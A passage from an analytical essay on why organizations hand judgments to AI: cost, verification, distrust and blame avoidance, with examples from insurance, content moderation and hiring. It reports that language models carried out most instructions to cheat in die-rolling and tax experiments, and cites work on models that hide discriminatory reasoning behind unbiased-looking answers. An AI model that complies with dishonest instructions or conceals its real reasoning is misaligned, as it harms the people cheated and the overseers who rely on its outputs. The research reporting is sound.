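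In their model, a firm and an employee have somewhat different favourite projects, and neither knows at first which project is which. The AI finds out with probability E and then recommends the firm's favourite. In the simplest version, the employee finds out with probability 1 − E if the AI has authority and 1 − kE if the employee has it. The value k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the employee values the firm's favourite compared with his own.

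Suppose the AI succeeds half the time, k is 0.5, and the employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite. With no AI, the employee always investigates, and the firm gets 90% of the best possible result. With the AI in charge, the employee succeeds half the time and the firm gets 72.5%. If the employee keeps authority and uses the AI as a backup, he succeeds 75% of the time and the firm gets 80%. Neither arrangement beats having no AI until the AI succeeds about 90% of the time.

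A firm might therefore choose an AI that is less accurate than it could be, so that its employees stay alert. It might even choose what Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the employees dislike. An article for Stanford's business school (Miller, 2020) gives the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An AI trained on their past decisions will probably copy that preference and keep them happy. An unbiased AI would give them a reason to read every application, but they might then use what they learn to argue for the same kind of candidate. Letting the AI overrule them reduces the bias, but the firm then loses their effort.

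These numbers depend on how sharply effort falls as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues give no example of a firm that deliberately held an AI back. The argument is strongest for people who can learn things that are missing from the file, such as the nurses who assessed Arkansas patients at home, and much weaker for a clerk who compares a record with a checklist. Where the argument applies, the insurer cannot rely on comparing the machine's 8% error rate with people's earlier 5%, because people may make more mistakes once the machine is in use.

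### What the accounts leave out

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. When a job combines several tasks and the employer rewards only those it can measure, employees take time away from the others. A claims reviewer paid for each closed file will skip the phone call that would have revealed why a patient could not do physiotherapy. The employer may therefore do better with a weaker reward.

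The same problem affects the decision to delegate. An insurer can read the saving per claim, the number of claims and the setup cost from its accounts. It has to estimate the extra errors and the harm, and it may have nobody assigned to do so. A manager whose bonus depends on savings has an incentive to count the savings carefully and underestimate the errors and harm. The insurer might then buy the machine even if its true borne share is well above 40%, because another department will pay for the lawsuits, perhaps after the manager has left. On this reasoning, an organization that cares about fair decisions should be wary of rewarding managers for savings from automation.

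### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

An organization can reduce errors by checking the machine's work. Suppose a $10 check corrects half of the machine's errors. Checking all the claims costs the insurer $10 million and prevents 40,000 errors, or $80 million of harm. The error rate falls to 4%, lower than when people did the work alone, and society gains $34 million instead of losing $36 million. But each check prevents an average of $80 of harm, and an insurer with a borne share of 10% saves only $8 of that, less than the check costs. The insurer will check only if its borne share is above 12.5%.

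Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience

Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for safety. These two limits divide tasks into four zones.

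| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. It may take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was a good one. More computing power makes both kinds of task cheaper to automate, but it doesn't give experts more time to check the results. Tasks therefore move into the runaway risk zone, where a firm can gain by using the machine's work unchecked while other people bear most of the risk.

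Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to get harder. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future checkers. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Today's experts also produce corrections and comments that developers can use to automate more of the experts' work. Hiring a more experienced expert may not help either, if wages rise faster with experience than checking speed does.

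Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they do not estimate where real tasks fall on their map. Their formula for verification is also debatable, because an expert does not spend five years checking an investment that takes five years to mature. They answer that the expert is responsible for the result during that time and will want payment for the risk. That answer makes sense for an investor with money at stake, but it makes less sense for an official who approves a benefit claim and never hears of it again.

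Machines might also make checking cheap. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers a model that TypeSafe AI built to make quick, structured decisions for other software. If such models cut the cost of checking enough, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a machine may share the blind spots of the machine it checks. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) that supports this warning. It found that nine leading language models acting as judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Machine checking can still help, but an organization that treats nine such approvals as independent will be far too confident in the result.

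Human checkers, too, may bear only part of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check it. In the paper's standard example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right answer is worth 14 points more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 more to the institution, so delegating without checking loses the worker 1.4 points on average and the institution 2.6. Among workers who are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, one who would save 1.3 points of effort by delegating does everything by hand, while one who would save 1.5 delegates everything. Two nearly identical workers can therefore behave in opposite ways without either being lazy or irrational, and a small improvement in the AI can lead a conscientious reviewer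 to stop checking its work.

### Checking a decision that has no agreed right answer

The insurer's error rates make sense only if every claim has a right answer. Catalini and colleagues mention mathematical proofs and protein folding as tasks where people can check a result without understanding how the machine found it. There is no such test for a decision about whether three months of pain relief is worth $1,000. A reviewer can check that the patient had three months of relief, that the machine applied the insurer's rule, and that it treated two similar patients alike. A decision could pass all three checks even if the rule values relief far too little.

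Hill distinguishes evaluation, which is assessing how well something meets a criterion, from organizational judgment, which is deciding which considerations matter. Even if evaluation becomes cheaper, someone still has to choose the criterion. An organization could ask patients, premium payers or elected officials to choose it, as the British government did with the price of a year of healthy life, but that is slow and people will disagree.

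Organizations may be tempted to check a machine's value judgments against past decisions. An organization already has thousands of them, each with a clear yes or no, and it can report the machine's agreement with them as a single percentage. In the verification formula, the time until the truth is known may be infinite for a value judgment, which would make checking unaffordable at any budget. If the organization counts the old decision as the truth, that time falls to zero. The formula then classifies the task as being in the safe zone instead of the runaway risk zone, although nobody has learned whether the decisions are good.

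Even for factual questions, high agreement with human reviewers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose the reviewers are wrong in 5% of claims and the machine agrees with them in 97%. If the reviewers were right in every disagreement, the machine's error rate is 8%, and the insurer's project does $36 million more harm than it saves. If the machine was right in every disagreement, its error rate is 2%, and the project benefits society by $84 million. The agreement rate is the same in both cases because it counts every disagreement as a failure, even when the machine corrects a human mistake.

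A machine that matches past decisions will also reproduce their defects. The Pennsylvania parole board's predictions had almost no relation to what prisoners later did, so a machine that imitated the board perfectly would have predicted no better. Acceptable answers also do not prove that the machine reached them for acceptable reasons. Catalini and colleagues cite Botelho and Wang (2026), who found that language models can learn to avoid open bias in their answers while keeping discriminatory logic in their reasoning.

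Past decisions are still a reasonable starting point. Experienced reviewers know things they cannot put into a rule, and a machine that departs sharply from their practice may be doing the job wrong. The cases where the two disagree are the useful ones to examine. In a trial on 10,000 old claims, 97% agreement would leave 300 such cases, which new reviewers could examine for $9,000 at $30 each. Where the old reviewer missed a fact, the new reviewers could say which decision was right. Where the disagreement is about values, they may disagree too, but the organization would at least know that it has a choice to make.

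### Reputation and liability

Firms can reasonably object that they already pay for their errors. Customers leave, regulators impose fines and injured people sue. These costs enter the rule through the borne share, which is roughly

borne share = chance that an error leads to a penalty × size of the penalty / harm

The penalty includes lost business. If one in ten of the insurer's errors leads to a payment of $2,000, the insurer bears 10% of the harm and delegation pays. Raising the payment to $8,000 would raise that share to 40%, and delegation would no longer pay. A law that helped four in ten victims discover the error and claim $2,000 would have the same effect.

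In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms that bear more of the harm raise their verification budgets, so experts keep their role in fields such as health care and finance, where failure is expensive. Firms that bear almost none of the harm cut verification spending toward the minimum. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI companies to start selling insured results, and expect the winners to be those that can afford to cover the losses.

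The strength of the objection depends on who gets hurt. Zillow, an American property company, used an algorithm to price houses it bought, and its home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after it overpaid based on those prices. Zillow bore close to 100% of the losses. Australia's government could keep Robodebt going for years because the people who received false debts could not switch to another government. A bank's customers notice a blocked card at once, but a patient may never learn that a different reviewer would have approved the injection.

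Liability is probably weakest for value judgments. To win damages, a person usually has to show that a decision was wrong, which is hard without an agreed standard. An organization can fix the procedural faults that courts found in Michigan and Arkansas without changing how it weighs one person's interests against another's. It may also try to reduce its share of the liability by blaming the machine or the vendor. A vendor's contract can create separate incentives, as with the companies that review claims for Medicare.

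Reputation can also lead the insurer to the wrong choice. Suppose the machine errs on 4% of claims and people still err on 5%, but the machine's mistakes make headlines, so the insurer bears 80% of the harm from them and only 20% of the harm from human mistakes. Errors then cost the insurer $64 per claim with the machine and $20 with people. The extra $44 is more than the $29 the machine would save on each review, so the insurer keeps its human reviewers, and 10,000 more claims a year are decided wrongly than with the machine.

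## Delegating to avoid blame

An organization may want a machine to make a decision because it is painful, disputed or hard to defend, even when a person could make it just as cheaply. Whoever chooses which of two patients gets the last ventilator, or which employees lose their jobs, may feel guilty and face angry people afterwards. The cost rule leaves this out because it counts only the harm from errors, and people also blame officials for correct decisions that hurt them.

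### Paying someone else to be selfish

Economists first studied this motive with human delegates. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. People could share nothing without hiring an agent, yet recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Hiring an agent apparently let people profit from a selfish decision without making it themselves.

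Other people seem to accept this excuse, at least in part. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, review experiments in which third parties punished people less for selfish outcomes when those people had delegated the decision. People also got less credit for generous decisions they had delegated. An official who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to delegate refusals and announce grants himself, roughly as Machiavelli advised princes to do.

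### A painful choice between two charities

The people who hired agents made money from it. Hüholt and Szech, economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether people also delegate a moral decision when the only gain is relief from making it. Participants could let a $5 donation go to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. The researchers carried out the choice of about one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate and never learn the result. The delegate was another participant for half of them and an AI they knew nothing about for the other half.

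The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. In it, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% delegated to the other person. The second study, which had more than 4,800 participants in Germany and the United States, also compared real choices with hypothetical ones. Its participants all rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Real choice | Hypothetical choice |
|---|---|---|
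| Delegated when the delegate was an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated when the delegate was a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability when the delegate was an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability when the delegate was a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their beliefs about AI to suit themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to each version, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. But those who could avoid a real decision by using an AI thought more highly of it. People who delegated also felt less responsible than those who did not, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI.

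The change in belief is small and may have a more innocent explanation. Participants may have assumed that researchers would let an AI give away real money only if it was good at the task. The reasons people gave in the first study are also hard to interpret. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. Most of the difference between the groups came from the 30 people who said the AI would make a better decision, a reason that only one person gave for choosing a human delegate. Those 30 people may have been deceiving themselves or may have sincerely trusted AI. They had little reason to expect better decisions from it, because it was a neural network that had learned to imitate participants who decided for themselves.

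Another result counts against the blame motive. Some participants in the first study had to choose which of the two donations to destroy instead of which to make. Hüholt and Szech expected this to increase delegation, especially to the AI, but it made no significant difference. In both studies, however, people who found the decision very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy, so they probably did not delegate out of indifference to the outcome.

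If people come to trust a machine because they want to delegate to it, human oversight of the machine will be weaker than it looks. The manager who would gain most from handing over a painful decision may also have to judge whether the machine is good enough to make it.

### Cheating through vague instructions

Delegation can also make it easier to be dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

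In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. One group of the others had to write rules for what the program should report for each number, and about 75% of them wrote honest rules. A second group chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% chose full accuracy.

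Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. The 15% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, but the numbers the programs reported showed the same pattern. The DOGE official's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants was similarly vague, so he never had to write that a history of plastics was objectionable. He may have been vague only because he was in a hurry.

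In the second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. Vague instructions made dishonesty more common among those who delegated, but about half of participants delegated whichever method they were given. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. The result is some evidence against the idea that people delegate to avoid blame, although a possible gain of 25 cents may have been too small to tempt them.

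In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating in the die game. In a second game, which involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human agent 85%. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

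Companies have since replaced those models, so the exact rates are out of date. But the comparison suggests that when an organization replaces an official with a machine, it loses the chance that the official will refuse. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating at the end of each user's instructions. A company would have to foresee every kind of cheating to rely on that.

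### Onlookers and decision-makers

People mostly object when researchers ask them whether machines should make moral decisions at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray gave Americans and Canadians short descriptions of life-and-death and parole decisions. About 240 people in each study rated how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5.

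| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| How a car should act when lives are at risk | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to attempt risky surgery, after which a child died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to fire a missile, which killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People also objected when the decision turned out well, so they were not just worried about bad results. Bigman and Gray attribute the objection partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. In the surgery and missile studies, they had told participants that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which must have encouraged them to object, but people objected to the parole machine without being told this. Myers and Everett later studied a related distrust in 2,604 people in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust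 utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants expected an AI adviser to be more utilitarian than a human one, meaning more willing to judge an action by its total consequences, and they distrusted advisers who reason that way.

These findings are compatible with the Karlsruhe results, because the participants were in different positions. Bigman and Gray's participants were onlookers, who could object to the machine without having to decide themselves. In Karlsruhe, anyone who turned down the AI had to choose between the children. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more eager to use an AI than people deciding for someone else. People affected by the decision generally preferred a human. In interviews, people said they delegated mainly to ease the burden of responsibility.

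The studies also compared the AI with different people. Bigman and Gray compared machines with a doctor, a military officer and a panel of experts, whereas the alternative in Karlsruhe was a stranger in the same study. About 70% of people in the second Karlsruhe study made the real decision themselves, although they could have used the AI. Many of them may dislike the idea of moral machines as much as Bigman and Gray's participants did. Neither set of studies changed the person's role while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from having to make the decision.

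In an organization, the managers who choose the system are tempted to delegate to a machine, while the patients or applicants are averse to it. Their aversion restrains the managers only if they know that a machine is involved and can make trouble for the managers over it. Even then, they may blame the managers less if something goes wrong. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. In another, people who had delegated a task that turned out badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine.

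### The moral crumple zone

Bigman and Gray found that people objected less when a machine only gave advice and a person made the final decision. An organization can therefore reduce objections by requiring a human sign-off. But if the person who signs has little time or information, the machine effectively makes the decision and the person takes the blame for it.

In what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites her argument about self-driving systems, whose users can be blamed for harm even though they had no say in the design.

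In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job in which a person sat for hours watching a car drive itself, and had switched off the car's original emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

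The threat of blame may lead operators to defer to a machine rather than take more care. Suppose a benefits officer thinks a machine has wrongly refused an application. If she accepts the refusal and it turns out to be wrong, she can say that she followed the system. If she overrules it and the applicant turns out to be a fraud, the mistake is hers alone. Agreeing with the machine is therefore safer for her, even if her own judgment is better. ICE officers had another reason to agree, because supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from a recommendation to detain.

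### Sparing people blame they do not deserve

Danaher, a legal scholar, argues that avoiding blame is sometimes justified because some choices are tragic, meaning that two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator has a duty to each, and saving one does not cancel the duty to the other.

Danaher takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that such conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday stops believing it when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba, he may still wish he had gone to New York. In the same way, the doctor may feel guilty about the second patient even if she chose as well as anyone could.

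People can cope with tragic choices by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting responsibility and living with the guilt, or by asking someone else to decide. Danaher points out that asking someone else often just moves the suffering to them. Facebook's moderators look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to, and some moderators find the work traumatic. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one could remove the burden altogether, but only if nobody then insists on finding a person to hold responsible. Danaher would limit this kind of delegation to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

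The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain responsible for the decisions they delegate. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and something goes wrong, he thinks they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever the result, as when two farmers who disagree about a shared field ask an arbitrator to divide it. He adds that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice, whether or not it is delegated. The comparison with the farmers is less convincing than this second point, because both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, while the hospital's patients probably had no say in the use of the machine.

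Organizations could also abuse the argument by calling an ordinary choice tragic. For example, an insurer that refuses back injections to protect its profits does not face a tragic choice like the doctor's. Danaher wants organizations to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests public insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. These safeguards would help, but the organization that wants to avoid blame may also be the one that decides whether its choice is tragic.

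Danaher goes too far in suggesting that an opaque system may sometimes be better because explicit trade-offs would bring back the burden of choice. A patient turned away by such a system could not tell whether the reason was a tragic choice or a software error. A published triage rule, with a lottery for patients whose claims are equal, would also spare the doctor that burden and let the patient check the result. Danaher accepts lotteries for evenly balanced cases but thinks machines are useful when there are too many considerations for people to weigh. Even if that is a good reason to use a machine, it does not justify hiding how the machine weighs those considerations.

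### What the blame motive predicts

The cost rule can include this motive if each case also brings a benefit from avoided blame:

(saving per case + blame avoided per case) × number of cases − setup cost > extra errors × harm per error × borne share

Suppose a hospital decides 200 disputed treatment requests a year and could spend $50,000 on a machine to decide them instead. If the machine saves $29 a case and makes as many errors as people do, the hospital saves only $5,800 in the first year and should not buy it. But if avoiding blame is worth $500 a case to the managers, the total benefit is $105,800, and they will want the machine. Most of that benefit goes to the managers, although the hospital pays for the machine. If patients would be angrier at a machine than at a person, delegating would add to the managers' blame, and they should keep the decision.

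If organizations cared only about cost, they would start by delegating routine decisions that are numerous and cheap to check. If they also wanted to avoid blame, they would delegate some rare and painful decisions early, such as whom to lay off, even when this saved almost nothing. They would also prefer to delegate refusals and leave approvals to people. Medicare's AI review program is designed to do the opposite, automating approvals and having clinicians review refusals, which suggests that saving money or answering public objections mattered more there than avoiding blame.

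An organization that wants to save money benefits from clear standards, because they make errors cheaper to find, but one that wants to avoid blame may prefer a vague goal and a machine nobody can fully explain. In Porter's thesis about distrust, by contrast, officials adopt rules that their critics can check.

Either motive could explain many real cases. Refusing welfare payments is both unpopular and very common, so a government could automate it to avoid blame or to save money. Direct evidence is also scarce. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most research on people's use of AI for advice measures intentions or self-reported behavior, rather than how far people rely on it in consequential decisions. A law that made managers answer for a machine's decisions exactly as they do for their own would provide a better test. The machine would save just as much money but would no longer protect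 managers from blame, so organizations that had delegated mainly for that protection would probably take the decisions back.

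## Which judgments go first: a predicted order and its test

Cost, distrust and the wish to avoid blame can each explain, after the fact, why an organization handed a judgment to a machine, but they differ more in which judgments they predict will be delegated first. A rough test of these predictions is to compare when eight kinds of judgment, from prison release to the choice of bombing targets, were handed to formulas or software.

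### Three forecasts

If organizations delegate mainly to save money, they will probably begin with judgments that are frequent, well recorded and made about people with little power to object. Records give developers past decisions to learn from. This prediction is wrong if organizations automate decisions about powerful people as early as equally common decisions about people with little power. It is also wrong if a law that makes organizations pay for their errors has no effect on what they automate.

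If organizations adopt formulas mainly because outsiders distrust their decisions, formulas should appear early wherever powerful outsiders attack those decisions, even where cases are few and savings are small. We should also find that those outsiders can check the formulas. The forecast would be weaker if organizations under attack adopted formulas no sooner than trusted ones, or usually answered their critics with systems that outsiders could not inspect.

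If organizations delegate mainly to avoid blame, painful choices should be among the first they hand to machines, even if those choices are rare. This prediction is wrong if people keep making painful judgments themselves long after delegating dull ones that come up about as often, or if organizations usually automate approvals before refusals.

### Eight judgments rated

The ratings below are the author's estimates, not measurements. They describe conditions around the time organizations first turned to formulas or software. "Outside distrust" means how hard outsiders with power over the organization were attacking its decisions. The cost score adds two points each for high volume, good records, a low borne share and little power to contest, and one point for each medium rating.

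| Judgment | Volume | Past records | Borne share | Power to contest | Outside distrust | Painfulness | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of online content | High | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | 8 |
| Credit | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low | 7 |
| Benefit fraud flags | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | 7 |
| Job screening | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | 7 |
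| Medical coverage | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 7 |
| Military targets | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | 6 |
| Detention | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 5 |
| Organ allocation | Low | High | Medium | High | High | High | 3 |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Fraud flags get a medium rating for records because an agency knows only about the fraud it caught. Patients awaiting organs get a high rating for power to contest because each has a surgeon arguing for them. The author also knew the outcomes before assigning the ratings, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

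If cost determines the order, these ratings predict that judgments about online content will be delegated to machines first and those about organ allocation last. If distrust determines it, content, detention and organ allocation will go first, and credit and military targets last. If blame determines it, detention, organ allocation and military targets will go first.

| Judgment | Early formula or software | Who settles an ordinary case now |
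|---|---|---|
| Detention | 1932–33, Illinois parole table | An official, often with a score |
| Credit | 1950s, point scores for lenders | Software, for many loans |
| Medical coverage | 1970s, published criteria for hospital stays | Software or staff, depending on the insurer |
| Benefit fraud flags | 1977, US welfare rolls matched with federal payrolls | Software flags and staff usually decide |
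| Organ allocation | 1987, points for US kidney patients | Software ranks patients and a surgeon can decline |
| Job screening | 1990s, keyword searches of résumés | Software sorts and employers differ in how much they read |
| Military targets | 2003, US software estimates of civilian deaths | An officer, with software suggesting targets |
| Removal of online content | 2007, YouTube's copyright matching | Software, for a large share |

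The dates fit distrust better than cost as an explanation. Parole boards, which were under attack, used a formula decades before most other organizations in the table, and organ allocation had a points system before employers searched résumés by computer. Credit is the main exception. The dates slightly understate the role of cost, because nobody could have automated the removal of online videos before there were any, and YouTube was only two years old when it introduced its matching system.

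The last column favours the cost explanation. Software settles many cases alone in content removal and credit, which have high cost scores, while officials still formally decide about detention and targets. An agency can use a score to answer its critics while an official still makes the decision, but it saves little money until it stops paying the official. Cost may therefore explain where software replaces people, though distrust may explain where scores are introduced.

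### Removing online content

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* records 3.8 billion such decisions by 367 platforms in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each decision, the platforms would need about 22,000 people working eight hours a day. The platforms labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated.

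That percentage is rough because platforms label automation inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually made them on the day the content appeared.

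TikTok has shifted quickly to automated removal worldwide. In one quarter of 2022, automated systems removed about 48 million of the 113 million videos it took down, or 42%, according to *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos*, a copy of an article in The Verge. In the first quarter of 2026, they removed 178 million of 184 million, or 97%, according to IT-Online. TikTok later restored 8.8 million videos, nearly 5% of the total. It had told the EU that 97.6% of the videos its systems flagged broke the rules, which would imply an error rate about half as high. The two figures cover different places and periods. The number of mistaken removals is probably higher than 8.8 million, since TikTok can only restore videos it reviews again.

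Users gained a right to contest these decisions while platforms were automating them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of those. The 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The right to appeal hardly raised the platform's borne share, since a platform that loses an appeal usually just restores the post and does not compensate the user for the days when nobody could see it. This may explain why TikTok automated more, even though the cost forecast seems to imply that such a right should slow automation.

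Distrust explains this case less well than its high rating in the table suggests. After years of attacks from governments, advertisers and the press, platforms responded by publishing longer rules. But outsiders cannot inspect the models that apply those rules, and a parole board would not have satisfied its critics if it had kept its points secret.

The distress that a judgment causes the people who make it is a more serious rival to cost as an explanation of which judgments are delegated first. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. RTÉ reported that its parent company, Meta, now lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, calls the choice "a no-win situation", because people complain about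 trauma when humans moderate and about lost jobs and accountability when AI does.

The timing points to cost, though. Meta had known about the trauma for years, but replaced people on a large scale only when language models could do the work cheaply. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by mid-2026 these models were handling half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and that Meta planned to raise that share to nine in ten for some kinds of content. Another summary of the Financial Times report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year.

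Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the machines judge better than people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. They could both be right, because average results can improve while results in smaller languages get worse, and a company that has cut its review teams will be slower to notice.

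### Screening job applicants

Job screening shows most clearly how an organization can make many errors and hardly notice. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 40 of them are well qualified, and a recruiter would need about 13 hours to read all the applications, at two minutes each. Software that wrongly rejects half of the qualified applicants still leaves the employer with 20, probably more than it wants to interview. The employer has saved 13 hours and can still hire someone good, but 20 qualified applicants have lost a fair chance at the job and will never know why.

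Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday for discrimination, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on behalf of a large group of older applicants. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. That number doesn't show how many of the applications a person read before they were rejected.

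Distrust has pushed employers both toward and away from calculation. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants unless the test was related to the job. A fixed test is easier to challenge than a manager's impressions because it produces a clear pattern of results that a court can examine. Outsiders were attacking the formula in this case, so an employer under pressure might have been safer with less calculation. Porter's thesis works best where critics dislike discretion more than the rule that would replace it.

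California's recent laws reflect the difference in power between employees and job applicants. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill passed in 2026 that would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the result. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed limits on how employers can use AI to fire workers, which unions had sought on behalf of people who already had jobs. The ban on relying solely on automated systems does not cover hiring, and rejected applicants have no union to seek that protection for them.

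### What governments report

Public inventories are a better source than news stories about failures, because agencies also have to list the systems that cause no scandal. The US federal inventory listed 1,757 uses of AI in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses listed in 2025. Some of the growth may only reflect better reporting. Asked whether the rise came from reporting or from new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA". NASA had suddenly listed 425 uses. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the total at 11 agencies had already nearly doubled the year before.

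Most of these uses involve no value judgment about a particular person. Agencies designated 445 of them "high-impact", which requires the agencies to test the system and give people a way to appeal. For each of these safeguards, about seven in ten agencies reported nothing, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Agencies may have safeguards they did not report, but a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know about them.

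According to MeriTalk, law enforcement accounts for about 62% of the AI uses the Justice Department has deployed, and administration and computing for about 23%, while most of its pilots and planned uses are administrative. An organization that automated its least consequential tasks first would show the opposite pattern. The cost forecast is compatible with the department's pattern because police work produces huge numbers of images and records, and suspects have little say in how the police search them.

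California's inventory is smaller and more informative. State law requires a yearly count of "high-risk" systems, those that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies listed none in the first report. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use, one in development and one discontinued.

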